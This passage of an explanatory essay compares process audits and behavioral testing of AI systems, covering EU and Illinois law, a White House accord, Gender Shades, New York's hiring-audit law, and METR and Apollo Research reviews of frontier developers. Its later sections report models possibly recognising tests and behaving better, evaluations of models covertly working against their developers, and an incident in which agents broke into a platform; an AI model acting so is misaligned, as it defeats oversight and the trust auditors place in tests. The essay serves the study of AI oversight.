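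The Annex VII procedure involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. The procedure applies to certain biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, although a provider that has fully applied the relevant European standards may choose internal control instead. The notified body audits the quality management system and examines the technical documentation for each AI system. It can obtain the training and test data where necessary, and it can demand further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can access the trained model only after other reasonable ways of verifying conformity have proved insufficient.

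The notified body begins with the provider's system and documents and does more if they fall short, much as a financial auditor relies on controls. The main difference is that a notified body need not run its own tests if it finds the provider's satisfactory, whereas a financial auditor must still do some direct testing of anything material.

Behavior still matters under both annexes. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds they define in advance, and to include the test reports in the technical documentation. Under Annex VI, the provider also judges whether the results are good enough.

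Neither route is compulsory yet. The EU has postponed the obligations for listed high-risk uses, which were due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not by itself satisfy the Act, which has its own requirements for a provider's quality management system.

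### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois has gone further by requiring outside auditors. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and audits begin on January 1, 2028. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

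The Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* details the auditor's task, and LegiScan's summary of the final bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), confirms that the legislature kept the annual audit. The requirement applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish and comply with a framework that describes how it identifies catastrophic risks, applies safeguards, reviews them before release, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its own internal use of models.

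Every year, an independent third party audits the developer's compliance with this part of the law. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls in detail, including whether the company has appointed senior staff with enough power to implement the rules. The auditor may see all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

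The audit provisions do not require the auditor to test a model. If a developer's framework calls for a test of whether a new model can help make a biological weapon, the auditor has to establish whether the developer complied, but need not repeat the test. The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. The audit therefore covers behavioral testing mainly by checking whether the developer did the testing it promised.

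Two clauses might lead an auditor to do more. The same part of the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, so a compliance audit also covers whether those statements are true. If a developer announced that its model could not help anyone carry out a cyberattack, testing the model would be an obvious way to check. However, the prohibition exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, and an auditor could often judge reasonableness from the developer's own records.

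The law also calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditing standards would require some direct testing of whatever is being audited. In Illinois that is the developer's compliance, so the direct evidence would be the decisions and test reports in the developer's files. An auditor could reasonably cite best practice as a reason to test models too, but the text leaves that choice open.

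### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, one-page agreement with four layers of controls and audits. The companies agree to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

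The third layer, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for independent assessments of "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This test of controls covers their operation but not their design. A monitor built to flag only questions about chemical weapons could operate as intended and still miss an attempted cyberattack.

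The accord leaves many of these matters to the companies, which agreed to meet and set standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it specifies no single testing methodology or common auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it does not define who is qualified to conduct the assessments or what independence means. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter requirements, but the accord does omit these definitions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, officials have since met the signatories.

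Like the Illinois law, the accord does not require an outsider to test what a model does, though it permits such tests and some signatories may prefer them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has arranged assessments by Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI says these support its commitments under the accord. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and access to monitoring systems. Apollo Research will examine whether selected models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Such testing goes well beyond what the accord requires, since a signatory could also claim to have met the commitment by hiring an accounting firm to inspect its monitoring logs.

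### Certificates for systems and certificates for products

Critics of process audits object that buyers will read a certificate for a company's management as a certificate for its product. Desai similarly warns that if an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favorable report, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system. A pharmacy chain choosing between two assistants could easily make this mistake if only one developer displayed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

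Certification rules already address this problem. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for organisations that certify management systems, prohibits using a certification mark on a product or its packaging, or in any way that suggests the product itself conforms. Defenders of process audits can fairly answer that a reader's mistake does not make the audit worthless, and that the remedy is a clear report. For the pharmacy assistant, the auditor could state that the developer's procedures for testing medication advice were well designed and worked throughout the year, but that the audit did not examine the claimed rate of 1 in 1,000.

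A clear report may not prevent the confusion, because people often describe an audit without stating its scope. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as requiring "safety audits of frontier AI models", although the auditor must judge the developer's compliance and internal controls. If a law firm's summary for developers can blur this distinction, a customer reading a company's website will probably miss it too.

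The defence also doesn't fit the EU's internal control route. A provider that completes Annex VI signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on the AI system to show that it meets EU rules. The mark is therefore a claim about the product, but it is based on the provider's own review of its quality system, documents and test results.

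## The case for testing behavior directly

If the pharmacy assistant tells a customer to take twice the safe dose, good training records won't prevent the overdose. On the outcome-centred view, an audit should therefore examine the assistant's advice. AI systems harm people through their outputs and actions, and many legal duties also concern effects. Under US employment law, for example, an employer can be liable for a hiring test that disproportionately excludes one race or sex, even unintentionally, unless the employer shows that the test is related to the job. Supporters of this view can accept that other claims, such as a promise to keep model weights secure, need other evidence.

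Behavioral tests also do not depend on the developer's account of its own system. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) give the example of Google's search results in *Auditing Algorithms*, an early proposal for auditing internet platforms from outside. Google had said publicly that it would never use hard-coded rules to put its own services first, but when another researcher, Edelman, ran health-related searches, he found Google Health at the top every time. An auditor who had read only the company's policy would have been misled. Users would probably not have noticed, because the results were still useful to them.

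Tests can also find faults that nobody designed a control for. In 2012, YouTube let people mark a video as a "response" to another, a feature meant to encourage conversation. This probably made YouTube more likely to recommend the response to viewers of the original video. Some uploaders found they could earn more from advertising by attaching videos with sexualised thumbnails to popular news clips. Sandvig and colleagues suggest that this could have discouraged political participation, though they acknowledge nobody had studied the effect. No one at YouTube intended the pattern, so a review of the company's intentions would not have revealed it.

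Sandvig and colleagues doubt that reading a platform's code would reveal discrimination. A discriminatory program is unlikely to contain a line that rejects applicants because of their race, and its behavior may depend on personal data that differs for every user. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking code, expert programmers publicly disagreed about what it did. Investigators made progress by running data through the code and examining the output. The argument is stronger for language models, since their weights are much harder to read than Reddit's code.

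### From housing tests to algorithm audits

This kind of audit comes from social science. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In one later version, researchers send employers fictitious résumés with equal education and experience, but with names that suggest the applicant is either white or Black. Because the names are assigned at random, a large enough difference in replies is evidence of discrimination.

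An auditor could test the pharmacy assistant in the same way by sending it the same medication questions from customers who differ only in name, age or fluency in English. The developer would not have to know or explain how the model treats these customers.

Sandvig and colleagues note that an algorithm audit usually targets one company, which has a reason to resist it. The early housing studies instead estimated how common discrimination was among many landlords and drew no conclusion about any one of them.

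### Direct queries, simulated users and real users

Sandvig and colleagues describe five designs for these audits. In one, the auditor reads the code, and in the other four, the auditor learns about the system from its outputs. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, screened more than 500 papers, found 62 audits of algorithms in public use, and sorted them by a version of the same scheme. The three designs below account for most of the 62, and a few studies used two.

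| Design | How the auditor gets outputs | Audits in Bandy's review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct queries | A script sends chosen inputs to the system and saves the results | 30 | The inputs may not resemble real use |
| Simulated users | Programs pose as people with different profiles or histories | 12 | Fake activity may disturb the system or break the provider's terms |
| Data from real users | People run set tasks or share what the system showed them | 16 | High cost, privacy problems and unrepresentative samples |

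Only four of the 62 audits examined code.

Direct queries are the simplest design when the system gives everyone the same answer to the same input. For the pharmacy assistant, a script could submit thousands of questions overnight. Simulated users suit systems that adapt to the person. In one audit that Bandy describes, Asplund and colleagues gave simulated users browsing profiles that suggested different races, then recorded the ads each one saw. Profiles suggesting white users received more housing ads, while those suggesting African American users received more ads for predatory rent-to-own programs. Researchers have also proposed simulated users for auditing large online platforms.

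Bandy singles out three audits in which the test could affect real people. In one, Lambrecht and Tucker placed job ads on Facebook for careers in science and technology. They chose gender-neutral settings, but the ads reached fewer women than men. Checking those settings would not have revealed the difference, which arose in how Facebook delivered the ads.

Data from real users comes closest to what happens in practice, but its quality depends on how the auditor collects it. Asking people what a platform showed them is unreliable, since surveys on other subjects have found error rates as high as 50% when checked against measured behavior. Screenshots and browser extensions avoid this problem. Sandvig and colleagues preferred to recruit many people to carry out prescribed tasks, partly because they had received legal advice that automated collection almost certainly violated the US anti-hacking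 law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That risk fell in 2020, when a federal court held, in a case that Sandvig and other researchers had brought, that violating a website's terms of service was not by itself a crime under that law.

These audits do not always find what critics expect. Several of the studies Bandy reviewed looked for "echo chambers", in which a search engine or news feed shows people only views they already hold, and most found little sign of them. An audit method is more useful if it can produce evidence against a suspected problem as well as evidence for it.

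### Gender Shades and its follow-up

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known behavioral audit, tested software that labelled photographs of faces as male or female. It examined products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. None of the three companies had published accuracy figures on standard tests of this task, and their documentation did not identify their training data.

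Existing test sets contained mostly lighter-skinned people. In one released by the US government, 79.6% of the people were lighter-skinned and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built a new set from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale. The researchers then ran every photograph through the three products and compared the labels.

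Overall, the products labelled between 87.9% and 93.7% of the faces correctly, which a company could have presented as acceptable. IBM's product made about 154 errors, and about 94 of them, or roughly 61%, were on darker-skinned women, who made up 21.3% of the test set (about 271 people). It mislabelled about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru also considered whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments could explain the gap. They repeated the comparison using only the South African photographs, which had consistent lighting and poses and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors in this subset were on darker-skinned women.

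*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) retested the three products on the same benchmark in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product mislabelled.

| Company | All faces, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
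| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 4.4 | 17.0 |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 8.7 | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 6.6 | 22.5 |

All three original companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. The poorer results for Amazon and Kairos suggest that public naming mattered. However, Raji and Buolamwini had no earlier figures for those two companies, so they could not compare how much each group had improved. The original three also knew which test they had done poorly on, and their improvement on its posed, well-lit portraits may not have carried over to the blurry images that the software often has to handle.

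These results are too old to judge current products by, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the gender-labelling feature. The audit still shows that an outsider can measure a product's errors without the developer's help, but Buolamwini and Gebru could not determine the cause. They suspected that the training data contained too few faces like the ones the products got wrong, but confirming that would have required evidence about the development process that only the companies had.

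### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 made an outcome measure a legal requirement by mandating bias audits of hiring tools. The city has enforced it since July 2023. The audit must be no more than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) wrote the detailed rules, which centre on the impact ratio. An auditor calculates this by dividing each group's selection rate by the rate for the group the tool selects most often.

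Suppose the pharmacy chain uses a tool to choose which of 600 applicants for shop jobs to interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 100 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 200 | 90 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 100 | 32 | 32% | 0.64 |

The tool selects 40.7% of women and 48.3% of men, a ratio of 0.84. It selects 38.5% of Black applicants and 47.5% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.81. Both ratios are above 0.8, the rule-of-thumb threshold in 1978 federal guidelines for spotting possible discrimination. The ratio of 0.64 for Black women appears only when the auditor combines sex and race, as the city's rules require. Gender Shades had already shown the value of combining categories.

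The law sets no minimum ratio, so the chain could publish the 0.64 ratio and keep using the tool, although it might face a claim under other discrimination laws.

The ratio also does not measure whether the tool chooses good employees, since a program that picked applicants at random would score close to 1.00. It does not account for differences in qualifications between groups either, so a low ratio is a reason to investigate rather than proof of discrimination. The law does not require figures for age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

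The city's measure can miss unequal selection when a tool scores people instead of selecting them. The auditor compares how often members of each group score above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio of the two rates is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men, no woman gets an interview.

Few employers have published any results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers largely decide whether theirs do. Nearly all of the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. An employer with a poor result could stop using its tool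 or conclude that the law did not cover it, so the published figures are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller (2025), in *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found that the city had done little to check these decisions. DCWP reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The failure was mainly in scope and enforcement, and it does not count against outcome measures themselves. A required process audit with the same exemptions would probably have produced just as few reports.

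### Choosing the metric

Critics of outcome-centred audits can point out that a developer with some freedom over the metric will choose one that flatters its system. The Gender Shades data show how easy this is. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (Le Merrer, Pons and Trédan, 2022) discusses how an auditor could turn the study into a pass-or-fail rule, for example by dividing the accuracy for one group by the accuracy for everyone else and requiring a result above 0.6. IBM's 2017 product was right for 65.3% of darker-skinned women and about 94% of everyone else, a ratio of roughly 0.69. It would have passed even though it mislabelled darker-skinned women almost six times as often as other people. The other two products would also have passed.

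A written testing standard may not ensure adequate testing if its terms are loose. In *Compliant But Unsatisfactory*, Jin, Asemota and colleagues (2026) studied software that US forensic laboratories use to estimate how strongly a DNA sample from a crime scene points to a particular person. Laboratories have to test the software before using it in real cases, and a standard called ASB 018 describes how. Jin and colleagues examined five published test reports and concluded that all of them could count as compliant but consistently fell short of the standard's goals. For instance, the laboratories mainly tested the software itself, although its results also depend heavily on an analyst's estimate of how many people contributed to the sample. Words such as "consider" and "address" in the standard allowed laboratories to comply with little or no testing.

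Fixing the metric, the groups and the pass mark before anyone sees the results would remove much of this freedom, particularly if someone other than the developer chose them. Publishing the underlying counts would also help, since readers could then calculate other measures. For example, anyone can work out the error ratio for IBM's product because Buolamwini and Gebru published their results by group. Process audits are at least as open to this objection, because a developer certified under ISO/IEC 42001 also chooses its own criteria, and readers have no counts to check that choice.

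### Failures outside the test

A behavioral test covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Le Merrer and colleagues illustrate this with a flight-search website that claims to list flights from cheapest to most expensive. An auditor who finds one pair of flights in the wrong order has proved the claim false. If a few hundred searches turn up no such pair, the auditor has only a statistical guarantee, because far more searches are possible. The pharmacy assistant accepts any text a customer can type, so testing every input is impossible.

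Process evidence has the same gap, however, if the developer's controls cover only the failures it anticipated. The developers of the facial analysis products could have tested them on darker-skinned women at any time. Buolamwini and Gebru found the errors because they chose different test cases.

Auditors can also explore a system without a fixed rule to check. In one such method, named after Sherlock Holmes, the auditor sends the system many specially designed inputs, trains a local copy on the answers, and studies the copy for suspicious patterns. Le Merrer and colleagues, who named the method, expect courts to give this evidence less weight than a plain violation of a rule because it is less direct.

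A more modest response is to limit the audit opinion to the conditions the auditor tested. DNA laboratories call these conditions the operational range. According to Jin and colleagues, US federal courts in two cases excluded the software's results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had established through testing. An auditor of the pharmacy assistant could similarly limit an opinion to adults who ask in English about the 200 most common medicines. That would leave some customers without assurance, but the developer and the pharmacy chain would know which ones. The limit has to reflect the errors found in testing, though. In the five reports that Jin and colleagues examined, the laboratories avoided describing errors as failures and did not use them to set any boundaries.

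### Systems that change after the test

Gender Shades tested products that their makers replaced within seven months. An update can also make a system worse without anyone noticing. Bandy describes an audit of New York City DNA software by Matthews and colleagues, which found that a supposedly minor change caused the program to discard much more data and produce less accurate results.

The obvious remedy is to repeat the test, which takes much less work than designing it, at least where a program can do the grading. An outsider could ask the pharmacy assistant the same 500 questions every week and notice when its answers changed, even if the developer never announced an update. The auditor would need to keep some questions secret and replace others regularly, because a developer could otherwise train the model to answer the test questions well without improving its advice in general.

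Retesting works less well when pharmacists have to judge each answer, as they would for the claim of 1 unsafe conversation in 1,000. For such claims, auditors have good reason to rely on procedures, which last longer than versions. But they can only establish that the procedures work by comparing them with the behavior of several versions.

### Testing the wrong system

A provider can also give the auditor a different system from the one its customers use. The best-known case comes from the car industry. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University drove two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads and measured nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 35 times the legal limit. The models had passed the official laboratory tests. The following year, Volkswagen admitted that its software recognised test conditions and fully activated the emission controls only during tests.

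In a milder case in April 2025, Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick language model to LMArena, a website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, where it took second place. Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it differed from the one released to the public, which ranked far lower when LMArena tested it. LMArena said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

A developer could easily make this kind of substitution. It could recognise an auditor's account and send its questions to a more careful model, or switch on a stricter filter during the weeks of the audit. A substitution could also happen without any intent to deceive, for example if an engineer set up a separate copy of the pharmacy assistant for the auditor and forgot to apply the latest changes to the system prompt.

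Covert testing is the best defence against a provider that gives auditors a different system from the one its customers use. The auditor can put the same questions through ordinary accounts and the official test connection, and a consistent difference between the answers would reveal the substitution. Simulated users and recruited volunteers suit this well because the provider does not know which customers are testers. Volkswagen's deception came to light in the same way, when researchers measured its cars' emissions on the road instead of in the approved laboratory.

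Le Merrer and colleagues describe two techniques that an auditor could adapt. The first detects false explanations. If a company says it never considers race, an auditor can look for two cases that differ only in race and receive different decisions. The second comes from copyright protection, where a model's owner trains it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs, then uses those inputs to check whether someone else is running a copy. An auditor who arranged such inputs with a developer could later send them from an ordinary account to check whether customers were using the audited model. The check would also have to cover the filters and system prompt.

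Covert access limits the auditor to what any customer can do, so the auditor cannot switch off a filter to see what the model does without it, test a model before its release or look at a sample of real conversations. Le Merrer and colleagues also warn that an outside auditor without a legal or contractual right to test may face prosecution, whatever the audit finds. An auditor who has a contract with the developer can get deeper access, but then the developer knows who is testing and when.

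A contract that permits some unannounced tests from ordinary accounts would give the auditor both. However, to state in an opinion that customers used the tested version all year, the auditor would also need reliable logs of which model, prompt and filters the developer had deployed on each date, and would have to test the controls over those logs.

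## Proposals that combine both kinds of evidence

Process evidence can serve three purposes in an audit, and people who recommend combining it with testing often have only one or two of them in mind. For example, auditors can use deployment logs to confirm which version of the pharmacy assistant customers used, which supports the behavioral tests but doesn't replace any of them.

Process evidence can reduce the auditor's testing, for example from 5,000 conversations to 500. This is controls reliance, as financial auditors practise it.

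Evidence about development controls can also guide the testing. If the developer's test plan has no questions about pregnancy, the auditor still runs 5,000 conversations but includes more with pregnant customers.

Or it can help the auditor decide how much to rely on tests the developer has already run. If the developer ran 5,000 test conversations and kept good records of how, the auditor might count some of them. The auditor does less work, but the assistant has still been through 5,000 tests. Financial auditors have a separate standard for a similar situation. ISA 610 covers using the work of a company's internal auditors, and it requires the external auditor to re-perform some of that work.

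The EU's rules for auditing large online platforms combine tests of controls with direct tests. The three general proposals below also use both, but none specifies how much good controls could reduce the need for direct testing.

### The three-layered audit

*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes audits at three levels. Two of its co-authors, Mökander and Floridi, defended process audits in the AstraZeneca study, and here they also call for technical tests.

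A governance audit examines the company that builds the language model. The auditor reviews the company's procedures, compiles a record of design choices, training data and tests, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires the deepest access, including to staff and internal documents. A model audit tests the model before anyone adapts it to a particular use. The auditor checks at least its performance, its handling of unexpected inputs, its truthfulness and whether outsiders can extract its training data. An application audit covers a product built on the model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is legal and suits the model, then measures its effects on users before launch and continuously afterwards. An application audit often requires only the access that any customer has.

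The results of each audit inform the others. If a model audit finds that the model confuses drugs with similar names, the auditor of the pharmacy assistant would check whether the assistant's developer had allowed for this and test the assistant on those names. If customers still got unsafe answers, the model's maker would receive the logs and should use them to retrain the model and correct its published description. The governance auditor would then check that the maker has a procedure for acting on such logs.

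In the proposal by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, governance audits can direct model testing but not reduce it. They call each kind of audit "individually necessary", so a company with excellent governance would still need model tests. They also find that governance audits directly address only a few risks, such as misuse and leaks of sensitive data, and that model and application audits deal better with misinformation, which would include bad medication advice.

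A good model audit could not shorten the medication test either. One benchmark they suggest for truthfulness, TruthfulQA, has 817 questions across 38 subjects, but they warn that a high score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field.

The exchange of results is the weak point, because the maker of the pharmacy assistant may license its model from a company that has no duty to share what its auditors found. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues would require companies that supply such models to undergo governance and model audits, but they leave open who should carry out the audits, and they note that companies usually keep governance reports private.

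### Criterion audits

In the criterion audit that Lam and colleagues propose, an independent auditor judges a system against published criteria drawn from a law or standard, then publishes whether the system met each one. The company submits documents, and the auditor reviews them and checks that they are true, for example by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation in an interview.

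Lam and colleagues worked out criteria for New York City's hiring law, which explicitly requires only the impact ratios. They added two sections. One requires the company to have a person or group accountable for the risk of bias, with defined duties that they have actually carried out and enough influence to change the product. The other requires the company to have assessed the tool's risks. They regard both as prerequisites for trusting the ratios, because a company makes many choices in calculating them, such as which data to use and whether "selected" means that the applicant got an interview or got the job.

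Here, auditors use process evidence mainly to justify relying on the company's own test, but also to decide what to examine. In one example, an auditor learns from the risk assessment that recruiters mostly contact candidates on the first page of results. The auditor tells the colleague reviewing the ratios, who then checks whether the chosen measure accounts for page position.

In Lam and colleagues' version, the auditor need not run any tests. They argue that auditors who do their own testing lack the distance to judge it impartially, and that reviewing a company's work is more practical when the company uses dozens or hundreds of algorithms. They accept that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping. The argument about distance is weaker when the auditor only repeats a test that the company designed, since the auditor would not be judging their own design.

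The approach also suits some systems better than others. An impact ratio is simple arithmetic on hiring records, so watching staff recalculate it is a useful check if the records are sound. But watching the pharmacy developer recalculate its rate of unsafe advice would not show whether its graders had recognised unsafe advice.

### AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for companies that build the most capable models. The cost figures are their own loose estimates, which they describe as highly uncertain.

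| Level | Length | Access | Methods | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with filters on or off; the company's written statements | Private test suites; some attempts to provoke failures; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; systems with all safeguards removed | Reruns of some company tests; extensive attempts to provoke failures; checks that the audited model is the deployed one; wider interviews | $1 million or more |
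| 3, high | Several years | The internals of every model; training data; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring of behavior and computer use; review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware and buildings | Several independent audit teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year |

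Organisational review and system testing both deepen as the level rises. A level 2 auditor reads more decision records than a level 1 auditor and tries harder to make the system fail. At level 2, company documents make the work more efficient, but the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore support using organisational evidence to direct tests and accepting some of the developer's results, but they do not propose less testing for developers with good governance.

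That does not prove a discount would be unsound, because the assurance rises at each step, while a financial auditor who relies on controls keeps it constant.

Their main reason for looking at the whole company is to avoid what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor is right about one component but wrong about the company's risk. A developer may run many models at once, including research versions, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, and the best-known model may be the best behaved. Someone who stole the weights could also run the model without the safeguards the auditor had tested.

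A system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. For example, a model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still help with it when another program links many small steps together. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when a model has worrying abilities.

The argument is persuasive for claims about a company but matters less for the pharmacy developer's claim, which concerns one assistant in one configuration. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in deeper audits.

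METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, has tried assessing several companies this way. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The study examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally, which tests of public products would not cover.

### Using the developer's own evaluations

Criterion audits and the assurance levels both have the auditor examine the developer's own tests. Suppose the pharmacy developer ran 5,000 test conversations and its automated judge marked 4 as unsafe, a rate of 0.8 in 1,000.

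The auditor first checks how the developer ran its tests, which should have used the model, prompt and filters that customers get. The auditor also needs to know who chose the questions, and whether the developer ran several rounds and reported the best one. The auditor might be able to find this out from the full test logs, but not from a summary of the results.

The auditor then reruns a sample of the developer's tests, as Brundage and colleagues recommend from level 2 upwards. This can reveal that the developer did not run the tests as described, or selected the favorable ones. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor compares failure rates instead of individual answers.

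A rerun is much less informative about rare failures. If the judge missed another 4 unsafe answers, the true count is 8 and the developer's claim of fewer than 1 in 1,000 looks false. If pharmacists regraded 300 random answers that the judge had passed, they would have only about a 22% chance of finding any of those 4. A better check is to give the judge 100 answers that pharmacists already know are unsafe and count how many it catches.

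The auditor then adds private questions that the developer has never seen. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to run such tests where the developer cannot watch. If the assistant does much worse on the private questions, the developer's set may be too easy or the model may have learned it. Either way, the auditor should no longer accept the results from the 5,000 conversations as they stand.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

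Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it uses its own tests and records to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has checked several of them. Its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR saw unredacted drafts and agreed that this risk was very low. Brundage and colleagues count the review among the first audits at level 1.

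In March 2026, METR (2026) reached a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, with more reservations. It doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests, which look for signs of a model working against its developers, were sensitive enough. The model might recognize a test and behave better during it, and METR knew of minor misbehavior that the tests had missed. METR said it was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents.

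METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was more critical. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and development, using AI research as its early indicator. Its models had already reached the top of most of its tests for this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The crucial question, according to METR, was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 0.1%.

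Five people at first gave other answers. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Readers of the published report could not have discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR expected the company to correct this.

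METR judged Anthropic's survey inadequate but still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence of the model's behavior, both from its own tests and from months of public use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR's verdict would probably have been different without that outside evidence, which would not exist for a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

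The terms of the review limited METR's independence. Anthropic could redact the report or veto its publication, although it did neither. It let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed a veto. METR wants future agreements to allow redactions but not vetoes. Outside review also remains partly at Anthropic's discretion. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

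### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for such access. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Risk also depends on whether a company's monitors cover all its internal uses of a model and how staff respond to alarms.

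Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

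OpenAI followed on November 16 with four organisations, which it names in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research will examine four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers' control and that they have not tried to do so in internal use. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of the project as six people for four months.
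- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is the plainest example of an outsider deciding how far to credit a developer's tests.
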